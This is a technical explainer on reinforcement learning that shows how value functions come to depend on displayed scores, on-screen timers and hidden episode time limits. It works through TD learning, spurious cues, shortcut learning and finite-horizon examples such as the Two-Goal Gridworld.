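# Value functions that rely on displayed scores, timers and hidden time limits

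## Value functions, returns and what an agent can observe

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many agents learn a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. In a video game, the prediction may depend on where the player is and which enemies are near, but also on the displayed score, a frame counter, or scenery that only appears shortly before a level ends. Training software often ends each game after a fixed number of steps without showing the agent a clock, and this hidden limit also affects the prediction. A value function can therefore be accurate throughout training but become inaccurate as soon as someone removes the score or lets the game run longer.

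### States, rewards and returns

An agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, one time step after another. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its introduction to reinforcement learning, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a description that may leave things out. The agent receives an observation and picks an action using its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each action a probability. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. One run from start to finish is an episode.

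The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, so the quantity that matters at any moment is the return, the sum of all rewards from that moment on. Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward loses about 63% of its weight for every hundred steps of delay, and with γ = 0.999 it loses about 10%. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. If every episode stops at a fixed step, the sum is finite anyway. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) note in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that γ can then be 1, although practitioners commonly keep it lower to favour early rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that in practice many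 algorithms optimise the undiscounted total but use a discount in their value estimates.

The value function of a policy π gives the expected return from each state:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

The value of a state s under a policy π is the average return over everything that could happen from s onwards, provided the agent keeps acting according to π. It depends on the policy as well as the state, so a narrow ledge above lava has a higher value for an agent that jumps well than for one that jumps badly.

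An agent that receives only an observation o cannot condition on the state. The best prediction open to it is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid O_t = o\,\right]$$

which is the average return over all the situations that look like o, each weighted by how often it came up. If those frequencies change after training, the old average is wrong, even though the network still computes exactly what it learned.

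*Understanding RL Vision* studies an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin at the end of the level. The agent's value estimate therefore amounts to its probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each step needed to finish.

### Learning to predict the return

The agent is not given the true values, so it has to learn them from experience. The simplest way, the Monte Carlo method, is to play the episode to its end, add up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and move the estimate for that state part of the way towards the total. The target is the complete return G<sub>t</sub>, which is known only when the episode is over.

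Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, waits a single step. After the agent has acted, received a reward and reached the next state, the algorithm builds a target from that one reward and its own current estimate for the next state:

$$y = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1})$$

The difference between this target and the old estimate, y − V(S<sub>t</sub>), is called the TD error. Training one estimate towards another in this way is called bootstrapping.

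Suppose the estimate for the current state is 10, γ is 0.9, and each update closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and its target. The agent receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with an estimate of 12. The TD target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the TD error is 1.8 and the estimate rises to 10.18. The agent then receives rewards of 0 and 5, and the episode ends. The complete return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, so a Monte Carlo update would have lowered the estimate from 10 to about 9.5. The two updates go in opposite directions because only the TD target uses the next state's estimate of 12.

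Because TD learning relies on stored estimates, it can update after every step, even in a task that never ends, and it avoids much of the noise in single returns. But an error in one state's estimate spreads to the estimates for states that lead to it. At the end of an episode, no further reward can come, so the target is the last reward alone. The target therefore depends on what counts as an end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard library of training environments, separates termination, which depends on the state reached, from truncation, where time ran out.

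A second small example shows that TD learning assumes the route to a state makes no difference to what follows. An agent has visited state B ten times. Nine times it went on to collect a reward of 1, and once it collected nothing. The visit without a reward was the only one on which it had come from state A. Without discounting, the Monte Carlo method values A at 0, the only return observed from there. TD learning, trained repeatedly on the same ten episodes, values A at 0.9, because A led to B and B is worth 0.9 on average. TD learning has the better answer if its assumption holds. If coming from A does make a difference, and nothing in B shows it, the Monte Carlo answer may be closer to the truth.

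### What the observation leaves out

A state has the Markov property if the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The full state of an environment has this property by construction. An agent's observations often lack it, in which case the task is partially observable.

A cook cannot tell by looking at a boiling egg how soon it will be ready, because an egg that went in two minutes ago looks the same as one that went in nine minutes ago. The cook's best guess is an average over all the eggs that have ever looked like this one. Remembering when the egg went in would solve the problem. A kitchen timer started with the egg would also solve it, though turning the timer forward would not cook the egg any faster.

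Designers of agents add missing information in much the same two ways. A still frame from a video game does not show which way an object is moving, so the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent that learned to play Atari games from the screen, receives a short sequence of recent frames instead of one. The CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* had no memory and saw one image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time, so its designers painted two small grey squares into the corner of each image, whose shades gave the agent's horizontal and vertical velocity. The agent still lacked other information. In one failure that the study analyzes, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and by the time the saw reappeared, the agent was already in mid-air and could no longer avoid it.

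Observations also often omit the time left in an episode. Pardo and colleagues point out that the task is then partially observable even if the agent sees everything else, because two situations that differ only in the remaining time look identical to it.

### From values to actions

A value estimate for a state does not by itself tell an agent what to do. For that the agent needs to compare actions, and the usual tool is the action value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage of an action is the difference

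$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

and measures how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. If a state is worth 10 and jumping there has an action value of 11.8, jumping has an advantage of 1.8. The TD error in the earlier example was also 1.8, and this is no accident: a TD error is a rough, one-step estimate of the advantage of the action just taken.

Actor-critic methods train a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values. The two can be separate networks or separate outputs of a shared network. After a stretch of play, the training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to estimate the advantage of each action taken. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The CoinRun agent learned with an actor-critic algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

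The critic influences behaviour only through training, after which the policy chooses actions without using it. An agent may therefore have a critic that depends heavily on the score display and a policy that ignores the display, or the reverse. Even during training, errors in the critic do not always affect the policy. If the algorithm compares complete returns with V(s), an error in V(s) shifts the estimated advantage of every action in that state by the same amount and cancels out on average. With bootstrapping, the algorithm also uses the estimated value of the next state, which depends on the action taken, so an error in that estimate can favour the wrong action.

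Q-learning has no separate policy. It learns action values and picks the action with the highest one, apart from occasional random moves for the sake of exploration. The one-step target uses the best action available in the next state:

$$y = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S_{t+1}, a')$$

DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. A misleading feature of the screen can immediately change a DQN agent's behaviour, but only if it changes the order of the action values. A feature that raises all the values equally makes the agent's forecast too optimistic but does not change which action it chooses.

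### Why researchers read value estimates

One reason to examine a value function is debugging. In *Understanding RL Vision*, the researchers searched for moments when the estimated advantage was unusually high or low. In one case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so nobody would have found them by watching it play. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), on agents for cyber operations, treats large and variable TD errors as a sign of unstable training, and action values that level off as a sign that learning has converged.

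Researchers often use a saliency map, a heat map of how strongly each pixel affects a network's output, to find which part of an image drives an estimate. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) computed saliency maps for DQN as the gradient of the value prediction with respect to the input, which measures how much the prediction would change if a pixel changed slightly.

An agent's value estimates can also keep changing after its behaviour has stopped changing. *Grounding Insight* (2026) uses a signal based on the TD error, which kept appearing after the agent had settled on the best path because the estimates along that path were still shifting. Later, the signal appeared only on the rare occasions when the agent strayed from that path.

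The most ambitious use of value functions is to infer what an agent is pursuing. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements that each pay a reward of 1 once per episode. They changed single features of a game state, held everything else fixed, and read the critic's output. In 95.61% of cases, the critic gave a higher estimate to a state with both a diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it than to any version missing one or both. The critic also relied on the agent's inventory as a measure of how far the game had progressed. Swapping in an inventory from late in the game lowered the estimate for both early and late scenes in 89.1% of the pairs of states.

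The critic's value estimates also helped explain why the agent ended 69.0% of 10,000 test episodes by walking into lava. Just before it did so, the estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases. In this version of the game, losing health reduces reward but dying in lava does not, so once few achievements remained, ending the episode early could give a higher return. The agent stopped walking into lava after Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, which supports this explanation.

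Such inferences are less safe where the policy does not act on the values. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examined language-model agents in a grid world and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It found that the relative value of candidate actions could be read from the models' internal activity, but the models did not reliably choose accordingly. It is not known whether this holds for other model families, but the result is reason enough not to assume that a value read from a model's activity is the model's aim.

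Anyone who uses value estimates for these purposes assumes that they track the agent's real prospects. An estimate that rises with a displayed score tracks those prospects only while the two are correlated. Such a cue is spurious if changing it alone, with the agent's actions held fixed, would not change the return. How does a value function come to depend on a displayed score, a timer, revealing scenery or a time limit that the agent never saw? How can an experimenter detect the dependence, and how useful is the estimate after the cue or the limit changes?

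## What makes a cue spurious

Suppose a level contains 100 coins, each worth a reward of 1, and the screen shows how many the player has collected. When the counter shows 40, 60 coins remain, and when it shows 90, 10 remain. For an agent that always collects every coin, the counter predicts the undiscounted return perfectly. Suppose an experimenter then pauses the game at 40 coins, changes the counter to 90 and makes the agent continue with the moves it would have made anyway. The agent still collects 60 more coins. The counter predicted the return but had no effect on it, so it is a spurious cue.

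The general test works the same way. Let c be the cue, x the rest of the environment's state, and a the actions that the agent takes from that moment on. A cue that predicts return in training is spurious if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid do(c = c_1),\, x,\, a\,\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid do(c = c_2),\, x,\, a\,\right]$$

for any two values c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>. The do(·) notation comes from the study of causal inference. It means that somebody sets the cue to a value, as opposed to waiting for a moment when the cue happens to have it.

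### Why the actions must stay the same

Suppose the agent has learned to run for the exit once the counter passes 80. If the experimenter changes the counter from 40 to 90 and lets the agent choose freely, the agent leaves at once and abandons 60 coins. The return drops sharply, although no rule of the game depends on the counter. Holding the agent's actions fixed separates the counter's effect on the game from its effect on the agent.

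A value function predicts the return under the agent's own policy, so its estimate can respond to a spurious cue and still be accurate for that agent. If the agent does leave when the counter reads 90, a critic that lowers its estimate at that reading is correct. The lower estimate is wrong if the policy ignores the counter, or if the policy's response to it reduces the return by more or less than the estimate implies.

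Reward models, which score a language model's answers, do not have this complication. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires that a predicted reward stay the same when only non-causal features change, such as the length or style of the answer. This requirement would be too strict for the value function of an agent that acts on the cue.

### Altering the game instead of the picture

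A game program computes rewards from variables in its memory and draws the screen from the same variables. If an experimenter paints over an enemy on the screen, the enemy is still in memory, and the same actions produce the same return. If editing the image were the test, every object on the screen would count as spurious. The experimenter therefore has to change the variable the object is drawn from, such as the enemy's position or the stored score, and leave the rest of the game unchanged.

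*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), a critique of saliency maps, distinguishes distortions, which change pixels but not the game state, from interventions on the game state. An intervention may preserve the concept under study, as when the experimenter mirrors a symmetrical playing field. It may also be "fat-handed", meaning it unintentionally alters other things that matter. Teleporting the player to the end of a level to test the effect of progress would be fat-handed, because it also changes which enemies are nearby.

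### State, symptom and coincidence

Some cues, such as the iron pickaxe in Crafter, pass the test because they are part of the state. But the critic there also used the inventory as a measure of progress, so a single feature can have both a real effect on return and a spurious association with it.

A symptom of progress is a cue that changes as the agent advances but has no effect on what happens next, like the coin counter. Such a correlation often exists only because the agent keeps playing in the same way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. They let Φ(s) stand for the part of the state that a network actually uses, and call that part confounded by a policy π if, for some state and action,

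$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(do(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same mismatch appears in the predictions of what comes next. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent reaches Φ(s) by its usual route. The right side covers every state that shares Φ(s), including those that the agent never visits.

In one of Suau and colleagues' examples, an agent in a maze sees a green or purple signal at the start and must finish at the goal of the same colour. A well-trained agent takes one path after green and another after purple. From then on its location reveals the signal, so it no longer needs to remember the colour. When Suau and colleagues added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other, agents trained with PPO chose the wrong goal because they had learned to rely on location alone.

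A simpler maze of this kind has a key near one end of a corridor and a door at the other. The agent earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and loses 0.01 at each step. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculated action values for this task, which can be used to work out what a critic would predict from the agent's location alone. If the policy picks the best action 90% of the time, the agent has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the last cell before the door, and the critic's estimate there is 0.994. Without the key, the correct value in that cell is about 0.68, because the agent has to walk back for it. Location does affect the return, since an agent nearer the door needs fewer steps to reach it, but being near the door is linked to holding the key only through the agent's habits.

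The third possibility is a coincidence in the training levels. If the only three levels with an orange sky happen to be short, the sky predicts a small remaining return. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a case in language-model agents that learn to call tools. It attached a particular pair of answer tags to factual questions, which usually call for a web search. When the same tags appeared in testing on a mathematics question, which called for a code interpreter, the agent searched the web. To measure such reliance, the study groups cases by correct answer and cue, then subtracts the average error from the error in the worst group. The average error alone can be low even if the agent fails every time the cue doesn't match the task.

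Symptoms and coincidences call for different training data. More levels would break the link between an orange sky and a short level, but a coin counter would still rise with progress in every new level. To weaken a symptom, the designer needs more varied play. Suau and colleagues found that DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, still handled the altered mazes long after it had settled on a good policy. When the store held 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, DQN began to fail in the maze with ice, presumably because nearly all the stored steps came from its recent behavior. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the failure in that maze, but random noise was not always enough in the corridor with the key.

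These experiments measured policies by their return, which matters because a critic that ignored the key could help the policy take account of it, as one remedy in *Breaking Habits* shows. Suau trained some PPO policies on raw action values and others on advantages, which subtract the critic's estimate. Walking towards the door without the key has an action value of 0, but its advantage is −0.994 because the critic expects nearly the full reward. This rare mistake then has a large effect on training, while walking to the door with the key has an advantage of only 0.006. In all three of his small grid worlds, the policies trained on advantages coped with unfamiliar starting positions and detours, while those trained on action values did poorly. The proof assumes that the action values come from the full state, for example from complete returns, and fails if the network that ignores the key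 also supplies them. Most PPO implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch, which removed the benefit in his tests.

### Scores and clocks on the borderline

A displayed score is spurious in many games, but the rules can make it part of the state. In a game that ends at 10,000 points, an agent with 4,000 points can still earn 6,000. If an experimenter changes the stored score to 9,500, the same moves can earn the agent only 500 more.

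An extra life at 10,000 points is a harder case. Suppose the game grants it only once and never ends because of the score. Lowering the score from 9,900 to 5,000 delays the extra life, and the agent may lose its last life before earning it. Lowering the score from 60,000 to 50,000 doesn't change the future return. The score is therefore part of the state below 10,000 points and spurious above it. A critic whose estimate changes steadily with the score over the whole range would be partly right, so it is useful to compare how much the estimate changes with how much the return changes.

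The extra life is also a problem for replaying recorded moves, because a recording that stops when the agent dies has no moves for that life. The experimenter can instead let the agent keep playing but show it the score it would have seen without the alteration. The agent then cannot respond to the alteration, and the comparison also works in games with random events.

A countdown that ends the game at zero is part of the state. If the agent earns 1 per second, changing the countdown from 30 seconds to 10 cuts the return from 30 to 10. A clock that only counts up on the screen is not part of the state, although it may predict the return just as well. In a thought experiment called Watch the Time, Suau and colleagues describe an agent on a grid that sees its location and the number of steps so far. If the agent moves at random, only its location indicates whether it is about to receive a reward.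 If it always follows the same route from the same start, the step count alone is enough to predict every reward and even to choose every action.

The two kinds of clock can also occur together. Suppose the screen shows a step count, while the training software ends every episode at step 1,000 according to its own separate count. Resetting the on-screen clock does not change when the episode ends, so that clock is spurious by the test. It still accurately measures the number of elapsed steps, which does affect the return. A spurious cue can therefore be informative, and an agent with no better source of this information may do worse without it.

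### Cues whose meaning changes later

A value estimate can also fail after training because of a cue that was never spurious. Suppose a game lasts 60 seconds, gives a reward of 1 per second and displays the seconds that have passed. At 50 seconds, the critic correctly predicts a return of 10. If the designers then extend the game to 120 seconds, the critic still predicts 10 at that reading, but the correct return is now 70. Moving the game clock changed the return during training and still does, but the extension changed the rule connecting the two.

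The right remedy depends on whether a cue is spurious. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes CausalPPO, a variant of PPO that splits the state into core and spurious features and gives only the core features to the policy and the value function, so the agent cannot exploit the spurious ones. This makes sense for a coin counter, provided the designer knows beforehand which features are spurious. Removing the game clock, however, would deprive the value function of information it needs, and every estimate would become an average over early and late moments.

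In some work on causal reinforcement learning, "spurious" refers to a different problem, in which a cause is missing from the observation. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Pong from recordings of a stronger player, with a mask hiding the opponent and the score from the learners. The stronger player tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better than they were to a learner that could not see the opponent. The misleading correlation is between an action and its outcome, and no visible feature causes it. Ordinary DQN learners did not learn an effective policy from these recordings. A version that assumes the worst possible outcome for every action the stronger player did not take performed about as well as that player.

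### Why training does not settle which cue the network uses

Let x be the agent's real progress and c a displayed number, and suppose that the two are equal throughout training. Suppose also that the return from each state equals x. The simplest critic that receives both is a weighted sum,

$$V = ax + bc$$

Since c = x, the estimate is (a + b)x, which is correct whenever a + b = 1. No amount of training data in which x and c agree can distinguish a critic that uses only progress (a = 1, b = 0) from one that uses only the display (a = 0, b = 1).

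The learning algorithm still ends up somewhere. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The squared error on one example is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ax + bc - x)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2(a + b - 1)^2$$

and its slope with respect to a is x²(a + b − 1), the same as its slope with respect to b. Both weights therefore change by the same amount at every step. If they start at zero, they end at ½ each. When x is 8 and the display is stuck at 0, the critic's estimate is 4, half the true return. If the weights start at a = 0.6 and b = 0 instead, the difference of 0.6 never goes away. They end at 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is 6.4. The starting point decides how heavily the critic depends on the display.

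The scale of the inputs also matters. If the display shows ten times the progress (c = 10x), the slope for b is ten times the slope for a. Starting from zero, the critic ends up with a = 1/101 and b = 10/101, so about 99% of its estimate comes from the display. With the display stuck at 0, it values x = 8 at about 0.08. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), a study of networks in general, separates how well a feature predicts the answer from how available it is to the network, and reports cases where networks relied more on the less predictive feature. The two properties are related, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available when it correlated more closely with the correct label.

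Examples in which progress and the display disagree determine the correct weights, but the critic may learn from them slowly. If the display is blank in 1% of the examples, only a = 1 and b = 0 fits all of them. But when both inputs have the same scale, gradient descent corrects the split between a and b about 400 times more slowly than it corrects their sum. The training curve could therefore level off long before the critic stops depending on the display.

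Neural networks face the same choice, and they don't rely on each cue equally. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape in randomly generated mazes. Either feature was enough to identify the goal. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, and agents favoured crosses most and black least. Some agents went on to train on another goal. If the new goal shared a feature with the old one, they learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. The order of training can therefore affect which of two equally reliable cues an agent follows. Brown and Young measured choices, so it is only an inference that a critic's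 estimates would show the same preference.

### Shared and level-specific features

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, built a general version of this problem, prompted by an agent that attended to the timer and background in the game Sonic. They keep the rules of the task the same in every level and change only what the agent sees. In level θ, its observation of state s is

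$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\left(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\right)$$

The function f produces features that look the same in every level, such as the player and the monsters. The function g<sub>θ</sub> produces features specific to the level, such as the background, and h combines the two into one observation. Each set of features can carry full information about the state, so an agent that relies on those from g<sub>θ</sub> can do perfectly on the training levels and badly on new ones. Song and colleagues call the difference between the average reward on the training levels and on all possible levels the generalization gap.

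The mathematical treatment uses linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost grows with their squares. In the one-step case, the state is a list of n random numbers, the agent adds its action to them, and the cost is half the sum of squares of the result. The best action is the negative of the state. The agent sees the state through two linear codes, one shared by all levels and one, with p numbers, specific to each level. As in the weighted sum above, any weights on the two codes that add up to 1 give the best action on a single training level.

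If the weights start at zero, gradient descent again puts ½ on each code. If there are m training levels and their specific codes do not overlap, it puts m/(m + 1) on the shared code and 1/(m + 1) on each specific one. On a new level, the old specific codes contribute nothing on average, so an agent trained on one level supplies about half of the necessary correction, and an agent trained on ten levels supplies about 91%.

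Random starting weights make generalization worse, because gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that appear in the training observations. With n = 10, p = 1,000 and ten levels, the observations cover 100 of the 1,010 possible directions. In the other 910, the weights keep their random starting values however long training continues. These leftover weights don't affect performance on the training levels but add errors on new ones. For these numbers and starting weights with a variance of 1, Song and colleagues' formula gives an average cost on new levels of about 0.05 from the split between codes and 50 from the leftover weights. An agent that did nothing would have a cost of 5. The cost from the leftover weights shrinks with the square of the size of the starting weights, so smaller starting weights help a great deal, but gradient descent alone cannot remove the level-specific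 part.

Song and colleagues also studied how network size affects the gap. In the full, many-step control problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. It shrank when they added linear layers or widened them, although the extra layers did not let the policy represent anything new. They attribute this to implicit regularization, the tendency of training to find simpler solutions among those that fit equally well. Larger networks also often did better on new levels in simulated movement tasks and in CoinRun, depending on the type of network.

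Networks with more parameters did not always memorize more. In one test, Song and colleagues hid the shared features, so that an agent could succeed only by memorizing each level's code. A convolutional network with about 600,000 parameters could memorize 30 levels but not 50. One with about 823,000 parameters and extra residual blocks, which add a layer's input back to its output, could not memorize even two. Large networks could also perform poorly on new levels. After training on 100 CoinRun levels, large networks designed for image classification scored between 3 and 6.5 out of 10 on new levels, although nearly all of them scored 10 in training.

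*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* reports an apparently opposite result, that deeper networks have a stronger bias towards shortcuts. Both results can be true because the cues differ. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a level-specific code is useful only in its own level, so a network that prefers simple solutions tends to favour the shared code. The digits of a score or timer look the same in every level. If the displayed value also rises with progress at a similar rate across levels, it behaves like a shared feature even though it is spurious, and adding levels or using a larger network will not necessarily reduce a critic's reliance on it.

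## Time limits that belong to the task but are hidden from the agent

A countdown that ends a game is part of the game's state even when the screen doesn't show it. Many tasks have a deadline like this. *Tensor Low-rank Approximation of Finite-horizon Value Functions* (2024) describes a wireless device that has five time steps to send the data in its queue over two channels. Early on, the device can save its battery and wait for a free channel with a strong signal. Near the end, clearing the queue matters more, so the best action is different even if the queue and channels are the same. A value function that doesn't receive the remaining time has to give the same estimate early and late.

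When a time limit belongs to the task, no reward can follow it. Training software also cuts off tasks that would otherwise continue, and the correct value estimate at such a cut-off includes the reward expected from continuing.

### Remaining time as part of the state

Let T be the number of steps in an episode and k = T − t the number of steps left at time t. Pardo and colleagues picture a task with a deadline as a stack of T copies of the environment, followed by one more copy that leads only to the end of the episode. Each action moves the agent to a new position in the next copy. The same grid square is therefore a different state with three steps left than with one.

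The value function has to take both the position and the remaining time as inputs:

$$v_\pi(s, k) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

The sum stops after k rewards. If the agent reaches a terminal state earlier, the rewards after that point are zero.

Someone who knows the rules of the environment can work out the best possible values by starting at the deadline and going backwards. With no steps left, every value is 0. With k steps left, the best value is

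$$v_*(s, k) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_*(S_{t+1}, k-1) \mid S_t = s,\, A_t = a\,\right]$$

The values for one remaining step follow from the zeros, the values for two remaining steps follow from those, and so on. Control theorists call this backward induction. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of remaining time was well established in control theory, but say that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked it. The best action usually changes with the number of steps remaining. According to *Finite Horizon Q-learning* (2021), a fixed rule from states to actions is always good enough in a task without a deadline but rarely in a task with one.

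An early exception to this neglect was Harada's *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (1997). A programmer can handle a deadline by adding the time to the state and running a standard algorithm, but Harada showed that this is inefficient because the algorithm does not use what is already known about the environment's structure. Suppose the rules of a game never change, and each move from one square to the next gives a reward of −1. What the agent learns from one move then applies to the same move with any number of steps left. A standard algorithm updates only the entry for the time at which the move happened, whereas Harada's algorithm can consider many values of the remaining time at once. Pardo and colleagues wanted to include tasks whose rewards and rules change over time, where this shortcut isn't available, so they gave the agent the remaining time as an ordinary input.

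Other researchers kept separate values for each time step. *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon* defined a version of Q-learning for tasks with a deadline. *Finite Horizon Q-learning* proved that this kind of method converges even if the rules and rewards change from step to step. The method needs a table with T entries for every combination of state and action, so *Tensor Low-rank Approximation of Finite-horizon Value Functions* compresses the table.

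### One observation, several targets

An agent without a clock can't tell how much time is left, so it gives a position the same value estimate whenever it occurs. Researchers call this state aliasing. If the agent learns by bootstrapping, the target for that estimate depends on whether the episode is about to end, which the agent can't see. On the last step, the target is the reward alone. On earlier steps, it also includes the discounted estimate for the next state. Training moves the estimate towards both targets, and it settles at an average weighted by how often each occurs.

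To the agent, the episode seems to end at random, with a probability that depends on its own behaviour. Suppose T is 100. If the agent always stays in its starting square, the episode ends after one in every hundred visits to that square. If it always leaves at once, the episode never ends there. The targets for the starting square therefore differ, even though the environment is the same. As the policy changes during training, the average target that the critic should learn changes too, and stored experience from an older policy contains endings at the wrong rate.

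### The Two-Goal Gridworld

Pardo and colleagues illustrated the effect with a small grid. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the top-right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom-left corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying in place gives 0. An episode starts in a random square and ends when the agent reaches either goal or after three steps. The agent learned by Q-learning with a discount of 0.99. It stored its values in a table, so the errors cannot come from a limited network.

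A square next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49 regardless of the time left, because one step is enough. In every other square, the agent may have one, two or three steps left. Pardo and colleagues count these three cases as equally common. A move that doesn't reach a goal then leads to another step two thirds of the time and to the end of the episode one third of the time. The estimate for such a square is

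$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(-1 + \gamma \max_{s'} v(s')\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1)$$

where s′ ranges over the neighbouring squares. With γ = 0.99 this simplifies to 0.66 times the best neighbour's value, minus 1. Two steps from the larger goal, the estimate is 0.66 × 49 − 1, or about 31.3. Three steps away it is 19.7, and four steps away it is 12.0. But an agent four steps away can never reach the goal in an episode of three steps.

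The table compares these estimates with the correct values for an agent that has a clock and acts optimally. The last column shows the average complete return of an agent without a clock that always moves towards the larger goal. None of the figures account for the smaller goal.

| Steps from the larger goal | Correct value, 3 steps left | Correct value, 2 steps left | Correct value, 1 step left | Bootstrapped estimate, no clock | Average complete return, no clock |
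|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | −2.0 |

Two steps from the goal, the bootstrapped estimate is the average return for an agent that always moves. It is right on average but wrong for every individual visit, since the true value is either 47.5 or 0. The estimates further out are too high even as averages. An agent that arrives from three steps away has used at least one step, so it has at most two left. The estimate of 31.3, however, also includes episodes that started in the square with all three steps left. If it covered only visits with one or two steps left, it would be about 23.3. Bootstrapping uses the higher number to estimate values further out, and the error grows with distance.

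The Q-learning agent without a clock therefore always headed for the closest goal, even when it had too little time to get there. From four steps away, it was penalized for three moves and earned nothing. The agent with a clock had a separate table for each time step, and it learned to stay in place when it could not arrive in time.

Pardo and colleagues point out that the optimal policy in this task doesn't require time information. Every episode allows three steps, so an agent that starts within three steps of a goal can always reach it by going straight there, and an agent that starts further away should stay put. This rule depends only on position. The agent went wrong because its training mixed together experience from different points in the episode.

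*Tensor Low-rank Approximation of Finite-horizon Value Functions* reports a similar test with five steps and rewards of 50 and 100 in opposite corners. Without a deadline, the best policy is to go for the 100, but the agent sometimes can't reach it in five steps. Two methods that learned separate values for each time step, one of them with a compressed table, achieved high returns.

### Why complete returns are not enough

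Monte Carlo training avoids the leak because it does not use estimates for other states. From four steps away, every episode in which the agent heads for the larger goal ends with a loss, and these losses average −2.0. Staying in place returns 0, so an agent that compares complete returns has no reason to set off.

But the Monte Carlo method still averages over all the situations that look the same, and in some tasks the best action depends on how those situations differ. Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem is a minimal example. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to stay in A until the final step and then jump, for a total reward of 1.

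Suppose that T is 2 and the agent, which has no clock, jumps with probability p on each step. Jumping on the first step gives 1 − 1 = 0, and jumping on the second gives 1. The expected total without discounting is

$$p \cdot 0 + (1 - p)\,p \cdot 1 = p(1 - p)$$

which is highest at p = ½, where it is 0.25. With T = 3, jumping on the first, second or third step gives −1, 0 or 1, and the expected total is

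$$-p + (1 - p)^2\, p = -p^2(2 - p)$$

This is negative for every p above 0, so the agent should never jump. The same is true for every longer episode.

With ten steps, the return from jumping ranges from −8 on the first step to 1 on the last, and averages −3.5. An agent that learns a single action value for jumping from A will therefore rate jumping as bad, although it is the only way to score. Its value estimate of 0 for A is correct under the policy of never jumping, but that policy misses the return of 1 available from jumping on the last step.

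### Value estimates for a balanced pendulum

Pardo and colleagues also plotted learned value estimates for InvertedPendulum, a common deep reinforcement learning task in which a simulated cart balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps. They trained PPO agents with and without the remaining time as an input. The agent that received the remaining time quickly learned estimates that fell as the deadline approached, exponentially with a discount of 0.99 and linearly without discounting. The agent that didn't receive it slowly learned a constant estimate.

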